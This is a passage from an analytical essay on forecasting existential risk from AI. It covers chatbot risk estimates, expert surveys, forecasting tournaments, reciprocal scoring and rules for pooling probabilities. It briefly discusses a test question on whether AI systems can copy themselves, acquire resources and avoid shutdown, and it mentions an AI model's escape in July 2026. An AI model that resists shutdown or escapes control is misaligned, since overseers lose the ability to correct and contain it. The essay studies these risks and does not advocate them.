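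We can estimate how much shared sources matter. Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the models are equally accurate, an average of n answers is only as reliable as an average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, the average of the 241 models is about as reliable as the average of five independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about as reliable as the average of two. Adding more models would hardly help, because the average would still contain any mistake they all learned from the same texts.

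Some of Kauk's results are harder to explain as simple repetition of published estimates. The typical model's estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More reasoning barely changed the models' best guesses but raised the upper end of their plausible ranges. More capable models might assess the danger better, or their developers might have trained them differently. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data, which would be a much better test than asking more models.

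The agreement among chatbots could also affect future surveys. People who ask several chatbots about AI risk will usually get answers close to 10%, and may take this for a consensus. If they repeat the figure when a researcher asks for their own opinion, the survey will partly measure chatbot output.

### Predicting what other people will say

Even a careful survey organisation can misreport what its respondents meant. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its LEAP panel three scenarios, describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. It asked the panellists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest to reality when asked in December 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these predicted shares as the probabilities that experts gave to rapid and slow progress.

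The critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the question had asked for something else. Consider two forecasters who both answer 25% for the rapid scenario:

- One is sure that opinion will be divided in 2030, with a quarter of the panel choosing "rapid" and most of the others choosing "moderate".
- The other thinks there is a 25% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 75% chance that nobody does.

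The first forecaster thinks the panel will almost certainly not pick "rapid" as its main answer, while the second thinks there is a one in four chance that it will. Their answers are identical because the question asks for an expected share of votes. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. A scenario can also be "closest to reality" without having come true, since one of the three has to be the closest.

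The organisers ask about votes because the scenarios are too vague for anyone to check objectively, and a vote gives them a definite result to score. The institute accepted the criticism and now reports the figures as predictions about what the panel will say. The correction matters because anyone adding up the risk over several possible futures needs the probability of rapid progress, and they cannot derive it from the 23% without more information about what the panellists were thinking.

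### Spread and change over time

Despite these problems, surveys can still reliably measure researchers' opinions. Grace points out that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey refutes both that claim and the claim that researchers broadly agree the danger is high. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave them at least 25%.

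Grace also argues that governments can't avoid relying on guesses about AI's benefits and harms when they decide whether to regulate it carefully or hurry it along, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. This is a good reason to ask researchers what they expect, but not to treat their median answer as a measurement of the risk. Grace and colleagues don't treat it as one, and they describe their respondents as experts in AI who may lack general forecasting skill.

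Asking experts the same questions each year is useful even if their answers are biased, because a bias that stays the same doesn't affect how much the answers change.

| Researchers' answers | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of being able to do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of extremely good long-run effects | 20% | 10% | 10% |
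| Median chance of extremely bad long-run effects | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for machines that can do every task 13 years earlier, but they did not become clearly more pessimistic about the consequences. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad effects fell from 14% to 9%, while their mean answer to the general extinction question rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered the extinction question in 2022, so the rise could easily be chance. Reporting only one of these changes could mislead readers about whether researchers were becoming more worried.

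Each wave of the survey also reaches a different set of people. The 2022 wave surveyed researchers from two conferences, and the 2023 wave added three more conferences and a journal, although researchers from the original two gave much the same answers as the full sample. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon.

LEAP avoids this problem by surveying the same panel repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a wave from April and May 2026 in which panellists again forecast when rapid progress would arrive. When the panel's answers change, the organisers can check whether individuals have changed their minds and read the reasons they give. They can't tell whether the new answers are more accurate than the old ones until there are outcomes to score them against.

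## Forecasting tournaments and the test of track records

Unlike a survey, a forecasting tournament can show whether its participants are good at forecasting, because the organisers wait for the outcomes and score every answer. Tournaments are therefore the obvious place to look for the third kind of justification that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, a proven record of good judgement.

Tournament organisers often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. On average, forecasters do best by stating the probability they really believe. Tetlock and colleagues used such tournaments to identify superforecasters by their answers, over a year or two, to questions on topics such as foreign elections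 and the price of gold.

The scores also support Narayanan and Kapoor's point that mistakes about rare events barely affect a track record. Suppose a disaster has a 0.5% chance of happening, a forecaster says 5%, and it doesn't happen. Her mistake worsens her score by about 0.0025. Saying 70% instead of 71% about an ordinary event that does happen would worsen it by more than twice as much. A forecaster could give probabilities ten times too high for every rare disaster and still have an excellent record.

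### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these methods to existential risk ran from June to October 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts. Published accounts differ on the split, but it was almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these numbers the other way round, but the same write-up counts 88 superforecasters among those who answered the AI questions. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI.

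Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation and could win prizes for persuasive arguments.

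| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Extinction here includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. Despite the tournament's name, neither outcome covers permanent disempowerment without mass deaths.

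The experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, and the superforecasters gave almost exactly the same figure. Both groups had a long record of natural events to count from. AI has no such record, and the experts' estimate for it was eight times the superforecasters'. Karger warned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so both groups' figures for AI could be far too high or too low.

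The experts were also an unusual group. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so some of the disagreement may come from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

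The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the two sides closer to agreement, but few people changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as ideal Bayesians would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when an embarrassing result is unlikely. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

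Participants who commented on the announcement gave more mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic question, then waited so long for replies that they forgot the details. Another doubted that anyone could settle such complex subjects in comment threads. If they are right, a better format might have changed more minds, and the institute later tried a different one.

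### Paying people to predict each other

Money can encourage people to forecast carefully, but nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, and few people will work hard for a prize due in 2100. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that nobody can score directly. The method puts skilled forecasters in two separate groups and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If you expect the other group to look hard for the truth, the best way to predict their median is to look hard for the truth yourself.

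In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize for everybody. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects it to lead to the same answer, they can win only by doing the modelling too.

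The paper also gives a more general model. A forecaster has some evidence about the true value θ and chooses a forecast *f*. She cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the other forecasters' average, with weight π, which depends on the prize. If she dislikes both kinds of error in proportion to their squares, her best forecast is

f = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

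If a forecaster thinks the others are unbiased, her own estimate of the risk is the same as the forecast she expects from them, so she reports what she believes. Otherwise, the prize gives her a reason to misreport. For example, if she thinks the risk is 10%, expects the others to say 0.4%, and cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best forecast is 1.36%.

Karger and colleagues recognise this problem, but reply that people have little reason to expect bias from forecasters with strong records. That reply is weak for AI risk, because many concerned experts think the superforecasters are badly wrong despite their strong records. Karger and colleagues also discuss other weaknesses. A forecaster may ignore something she knows if she thinks the other group doesn't know it. Large teams help, because if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the information,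 the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Forecasters might also be lazy or collude with friends in the other group.

Reciprocal scoring did well in a randomised experiment. The researchers asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast outcomes such as the weather, share prices and COVID-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. Some could win $100 for accuracy, some could win it for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and the rest could win it only by luck. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for those rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel and −0.34 for the rest. On a second measure, which covered the whole range each person thought plausible, rewarding accuracy directly did slightly better. This is good evidence for questions on which careful people end up near the same answer, but the experiment didn't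 cover those on which they stay far apart.

In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. They were scored on those predictions, which removed the reason to misreport their own beliefs but meant that a high score showed knowledge of other people's opinions. Participants with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, though there were only 16 people in the first group and five in the second.

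If people who are good at predicting others are also good at predicting AI, these scores favour the lower estimates. Hadshar offers another explanation, that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know each other and have discussed forecasts for years. The scores could also partly reflect a habit of assuming that other people think as we do. People with this habit score well when their own estimate is close to the group's median, whether that median is 0.4% or 20%. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the best-scoring superforecasters gave estimates well below their group's median of 0.38%.

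### The first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
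| AI's score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

We can estimate how strongly this favours the experts by treating each group as a single forecaster. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the groups' probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same fact, that language models improved quickly. If we count them as one surprise, the evidence favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, and it reflects how well each group understood the pace of AI rather than its dangers.

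Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields had almost identical scores, even though the experts did better on AI. The experts were less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Perhaps the experts tended to expect fast progress in whatever technology they studied, and this happened to be right for AI.

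Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change and to assume that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule has a better short-run record than most of the participants, but that record is not evidence that extinction is impossible, even though the rule implies that humanity will never go extinct.

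The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on any of the long-run risks. With only 38 questions, it could have missed a modest correlation, but for now the results give no good reason to favor either 0.38% or 3%. More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

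Even a strong correlation over eight years would not show whether forecasting skill lasts over eighty. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones.

### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel, with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, and AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done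 well.

Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most people's. The best score was 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. That summer, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters had given this a 5% chance within the year.

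Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%, and the forecasters were also fairly close on most other tests. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research output. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

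This makes it hard to infer anything about catastrophe, which would be an effect on the world rather than a test score. However, the superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is also an effect on the world. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI surpasses people by 2050 and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. Her estimate of the risk is then 1%. If she learns that such AI will certainly arrive by 2050, her estimate rises to 5%, but it can't rise any further unless she changes her mind about how dangerous that AI would be. Faster progress might lead her to raise the 5%, since governments would have less time to prepare. She might instead lower it if AI acquires abilities that she expected to be dangerous and nothing terrible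 happens.

Comparing forecasts from the 2022 tournament with those from a follow-up survey doesn't show that superforecasters would be more worried if they expected AI to advance faster. In the follow-up, organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 was then 1%, whereas the same people had put extinction caused by AI at 0.225%. Hadshar describes this as more than quadrupling their forecast of extinction by AI. But the follow-up question asked about extinction from any cause, which the superforecasters had already put at 1%.

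### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) provides better evidence. It describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks in 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

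The sceptics' median probability for existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and accounts of the project cite either figure. Many participants whose estimates moved said the arguments weren't the reason. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain their disagreement.

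The two groups also agreed that AI would probably surpass people. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, and the concerned group gave 88%. If the sceptics thought all the danger came from such systems, becoming certain that they would arrive would raise the sceptics' risk estimate only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

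They did disagree about what happens next. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. Severe harm included existential catastrophe but also other events, such as a sharp fall in population. If AI moves from matching people to dominating them much faster than the sceptics expect, some of the danger they expect in later centuries would come in this one. Todd's results therefore give the sceptics reason to raise their estimates for this century only if forecasters are as wrong about progress beyond human level as they have been about progress towards it.

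The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, as when large mammals died out on most continents after humans appeared. This is the reference class problem again, and eight weeks of discussion did not resolve it.

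Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

Despite this apparent willingness to change their minds, the sceptics expected to change them very little. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. If her estimate is 0.1% and has a 1% chance of rising to 1%, it must have a 99% chance of falling to about 0.091%. So the sceptics were by far most likely to become very slightly more sceptical. The escape of an OpenAI model in July 2026 resembles part of what the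 question describes, but the question requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

For the median pair of participants, one of the best questions would close the gap by about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5%. Halving the gap would take 14 independent questions that each closed 5% of what remained. Real questions about AI overlap, so it would probably take more. Popular subjects of debate, such as AI's near-term effects on the economy, were even less informative.

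### What an uneventful outcome can show

If no AI catastrophe happens, we will learn little about which of two low forecasts was better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050 and another gives 5%. If 2050 arrives without one, the first had given that outcome a probability of 99.5% and the second 95%. The evidence favours the first by 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05 to 1. Someone who initially thought each was equally likely to be right should then give the first a 51% chance. It would take about 65 independent results like this to favour the first by 20 to 1.

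A catastrophe would be much more informative, favouring the second forecaster by 10 to 1, but nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

Larger disagreements can still be hard to resolve. If humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI, that outcome will favour the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration over the concerned group by only 1.25 to 1, even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. For the tournament's extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3%, the ratio will be 1.03 to 1. Waiting is a good test only of very high estimates. If no catastrophe occurred by 2050, that would favour the 0.5% forecaster over someone who had given a 90% chance by about 10 to 1.

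### Forecasts by AI models

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. It uses the four eligible models, at most one per model family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. At launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model does its own web research, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The published figure is the median of the four.

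| Chance of a global catastrophe | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: AIRO, 10 September 2026 | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: LEAP's median expert | not given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause: AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

The AI models give higher risk estimates than the human experts, especially for the period after 2030. Their figures imply a risk from AI of about 0.01% over the first year, then an average of 0.14% a year until 2030 and 0.28% a year from 2030 to 2050. An uneventful year or two will therefore barely test the 6% estimate.

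The models' estimates for 2050 also differ, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The four estimates are not independent, because the models come from two companies and, like those in Kauk's study, probably learned from much of the same text. They can also look up published estimates, including LEAP's, before answering.

The argument for listening to superforecasters is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model matched them on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters couldn't update their answers or work in teams, although trials have shown that teams do better than individuals. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*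 adds that the questions scored so far mostly concern the near future and subjects with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage. This second objection is a good one, and it matters more for existential risk than who is ahead, because the question of extinction by AI is long-term and has little data.

The models already show signs of forecasting less well on more unusual questions. Alexander reports that about a year before AIRO's launch, the institute found AI models significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at normal ones. Experts he spoke to thought the models had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. Like people, AI models have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which is the error that matters most for this subject.

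The institute is studying causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and play on many times, which shows what difference the decision made. The same method could test forecasts of rare disasters. If a model forecasts a 1% chance that a civilisation will collapse, and the forecast is right, a thousand replays should produce about ten collapses. Nobody can build such a record for real extinctions. But a good record in Freeciv would show only that a model can forecast rare disasters in a game whose rules are fixed and known.

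## Combining judgements that disagree

Most of the figures people quote from surveys and tournaments are medians. The median is only one way to combine estimates, and when people disagree as much as they do about AI, a different method can give an answer several times higher or lower.

Combining estimates helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose 25 people measure a room that is 5 metres long, and each misreads the tape by about 5 centimetres, some too high and some too low. Their average reading will typically be off by about 1 centimetre. But if they all use the same stretched tape, on which the room measures 4.9 metres, their average will be about 10 centimetres too short, and adding another thousand people wouldn't correct that error.

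On short-run questions in the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, so some individual errors evidently cancelled out. Nobody knows how much of the error in estimates of AI risk is shared by forecasters and would therefore remain after combining their estimates.

### Five forecasters and three rules

Suppose five people put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% and 50%. The arithmetic mean of their estimates is 13.1%, and the median is 3%.

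The geometric mean of odds uses the odds against catastrophe, which are 999 to 1, 249 to 1, 32.3 to 1, 7.3 to 1 and 1 to 1. Multiplying the five gives about 59 million, and the fifth root of that is 35.8. Odds of 35.8 to 1 against are a probability of 1/36.8, or about 2.7%.

Changing one answer at a time shows which forecasters matter most under each rule.

| | Original answers | Lowest falls from 0.1% to one in a million | Middle rises from 3% to 6% | Highest rises from 50% to 90% |
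|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 21.1% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 4.2% |

The highest answer contributes 10 of the arithmetic mean's 13.1 percentage points. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at either end, and a single answer of zero would make it zero whatever the other four people said. The median is the middle answer, and changing the other answers doesn't affect it as long as each stays on the same side of it.

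This also affects who can gain by exaggerating. The most worried forecaster could raise the mean to 23.1% by claiming to be certain of catastrophe. The least worried could cut the geometric mean of odds to about 0.2% by reporting a probability of one in a billion. Neither could move the median this way, but medians for several related outcomes may not sum correctly. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) proves that, except in trivial cases, any rule for combining whole sets of probabilities is open to this kind of misreporting if it meets two mild conditions.

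### What each rule preserves

Linear pooling means taking an arithmetic mean of people's probabilities, weighted equally or unequally. Its formal justification starts from two requirements. First, if everyone holds the same opinions, the group should hold them too. Second, the group's probability for an event should depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. When there are at least three possible outcomes, linear pooling is the only method that meets both requirements, as Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*.

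Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as the geometric mean of odds. With more outcomes, it can break the second requirement in an awkward way:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment without extinction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 1% | 9% | 90% |
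| Forecaster B | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| Linear pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.1% | 3.1% | 93.8% |

Both forecasters put the total risk of existential catastrophe at 10%, but logarithmic pooling gives about 6%. It would have given 10% if the organiser had asked only whether an existential catastrophe would occur. An organiser who uses logarithmic pooling can therefore change the combined risk by dividing the outcomes differently.

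The argument for logarithmic pooling is that it gives the same result whether a group combines its estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk at 2% and another at 50%. A test then gives a warning, which both agree had an 80% chance of appearing if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 20% chance if it is not. The forecasters' estimates should rise to 7.5% and 80%, which average 44%. But if the group first averages the original estimates, getting 26%, and then applies the evidence, it gets 58%. Logarithmic pooling gives 36% in either order. Without this property, called external Bayesianity, someone could influence the group's estimate by choosing when to release the evidence.

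Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), doubt that this is a serious fault in linear pooling. The second forecaster gave the warning a higher probability than the first did, 50% against 21%, so she should get more weight once it occurs. If the weights change in proportion to those probabilities, from equal to about 30% and 70%, linear pooling also gives 58% in either order.

No pooling rule has every property that people have wanted. Any rule that meets the two requirements for linear pooling is a linear pool, and a linear pool with fixed weights satisfies external Bayesianity only if one person gets all the weight. Anyone choosing a rule must therefore give up external Bayesianity, one of the two requirements for linear pooling, or the principle that no single person should dictate the result.

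Both methods can also fail to preserve the forecasters' agreement that two events are independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two laboratories a 10% chance of a serious accident, another gives each 50%, and both think the accidents are independent. On average, they give each laboratory a 30% chance of an accident and a 13% chance that both have one, but independence would make the chance of both 9%. Elkin and Pettigrew count this as a drawback. It seems harmless if we don't know which forecaster is right, because an accident at one laboratory would then be a reason to trust the more pessimistic forecaster about the other.

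### Why the numbers alone cannot settle it

The best rule also depends on where the estimates came from. Suppose two experts both start at 1% and move to 10% after studying the evidence. If they read the same report, the group should stay at 10%. If they found independent evidence, each piece multiplied the odds by 11, and together the two pieces raise the risk to 55%. No average of two 10% estimates can give 55%. When the evidence is independent, Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling, which combines the evidence instead of averaging the conclusions. They think logarithmic pooling suits people who share all their information, and that linear pooling is justified mainly as a fair procedure.

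*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a stronger argument for linear pooling. If one of several experts has taken everything into account, the others add no information, and nobody can tell which expert that is, then the right probability is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. On that assumption, the combined probability for the five forecasters is 13.1%, even though four of them gave lower figures.

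Two examples from the discussion of that essay show how much depends on the assumption. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain, but the tenth person is wrong. In the other, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine people look at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth searches a database, finds the sequence in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and says 1 in 10. Here the tenth person is the one to trust, even though the ten estimates are the same as in the lottery example.

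Past scores help somewhat in choosing a rule for ordinary questions. A commenter on the essay reports that medians and averages of log odds consistently beat averages of probabilities on the forecasting platform Metaculus. But *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* notes that linear pooling often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to fit past data too closely. These results are little help in deciding whether to combine five answers between 0.1% and 50% into 3% or 13%, because common scoring rules barely penalise errors about rare events.

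### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All three rules treat the five forecasters as equally reliable. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by their performance on test questions. The questions come from each expert's own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will. For each quantity, the expert gives a low, middle and high value. In the expert's judgement, the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being below these values.

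The model gives each expert two scores, one for statistical accuracy and one for informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should miss about two answers. An expert who misses ten or more gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that less than once in 100,000 times. Informativeness is higher when the ranges are narrower. An expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores, so an expert whose ranges are narrow but usually wrong gets little weight.

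Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, examined 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. They weighted experts by their performance on about 80% of the questions in each study, then scored the combined judgements on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen less than once in five million times if the methods were equally good. Randomly shuffling answers between experts showed that luck could not explain the differences in their performance.

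Most of the gain in accuracy from performance weighting came from asking experts how uncertain they were. Compared with a plain average of the experts' middle values, Cooke and colleagues report a 65% improvement from performance weighting and a 46% improvement from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. The plain average's typical error was 1.65 and 1.46 times as large, respectively, so performance weighting reduced the error by about 39% and equal weighting of full ranges reduced it by about 32%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true answer, 200.

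Performance weighting did better overall mainly because it produced narrower ranges, although its statistical accuracy on new questions was slightly worse than equal weighting's. Narrower ranges are useful to an engineer choosing the height of a flood wall, but for AI risk they could give a false impression of knowledge.

### Test questions for an unprecedented event

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, say it is best to test experts on predictions about the same subject as the real question, and on past results in a neighbouring subject only as a last resort. They describe a study of a parasite that had begun to infect another species of oyster. There were no data on that combination, so the organisers tested the experts on the same parasite in a different oyster, and on a related parasite in the same oyster.

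For AI, organisers could ask experts how a new model will score on a hacking test, how often a safeguard will fail next year, or how soon a government will respond to an incident. Good answers would show that an expert understands current systems and knows the limits of their knowledge. But none of these questions tests whether an expert can judge the step from a serious incident to permanent loss of control, which is where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most. The biologists had at least seen the parasite and the oyster separately, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence in any setting.

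Hanea and Nane also argue that test questions should have the same format as the real one, because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. A couple of studies found that experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging the connections between quantities. Estimating AI risk requires a lot of judgement about such connections.

Weighting participants in the 2022 tournament by their short-run accuracy would probably have changed the average estimate of AI risk very little, because their accuracy was almost unrelated to their risk estimates. Touzet and colleagues recommend calibrated elicitation for AI risk models, and it could work well for inputs such as the success rate of cyberattacks. But even in established fields, researchers can rarely check the final answers. Colson and Cooke acknowledge this in *Cross validation for the classical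 model of structured expert judgment* (2017), so they have to validate the method on the test questions.

### Structured discussion

Experts can also try to reduce their disagreement before anyone combines their answers. In an open meeting, a confident or senior person can sway the rest. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping answers anonymous. Experts reply separately, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates over several rounds.

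The IDEA protocol allows more direct argument. Its name stands for four steps:

1. **Investigate.** Each person studies the question and makes a private estimate.
2. **Discuss.** The group sees the estimates, compares reasons and clears up differences in meaning.
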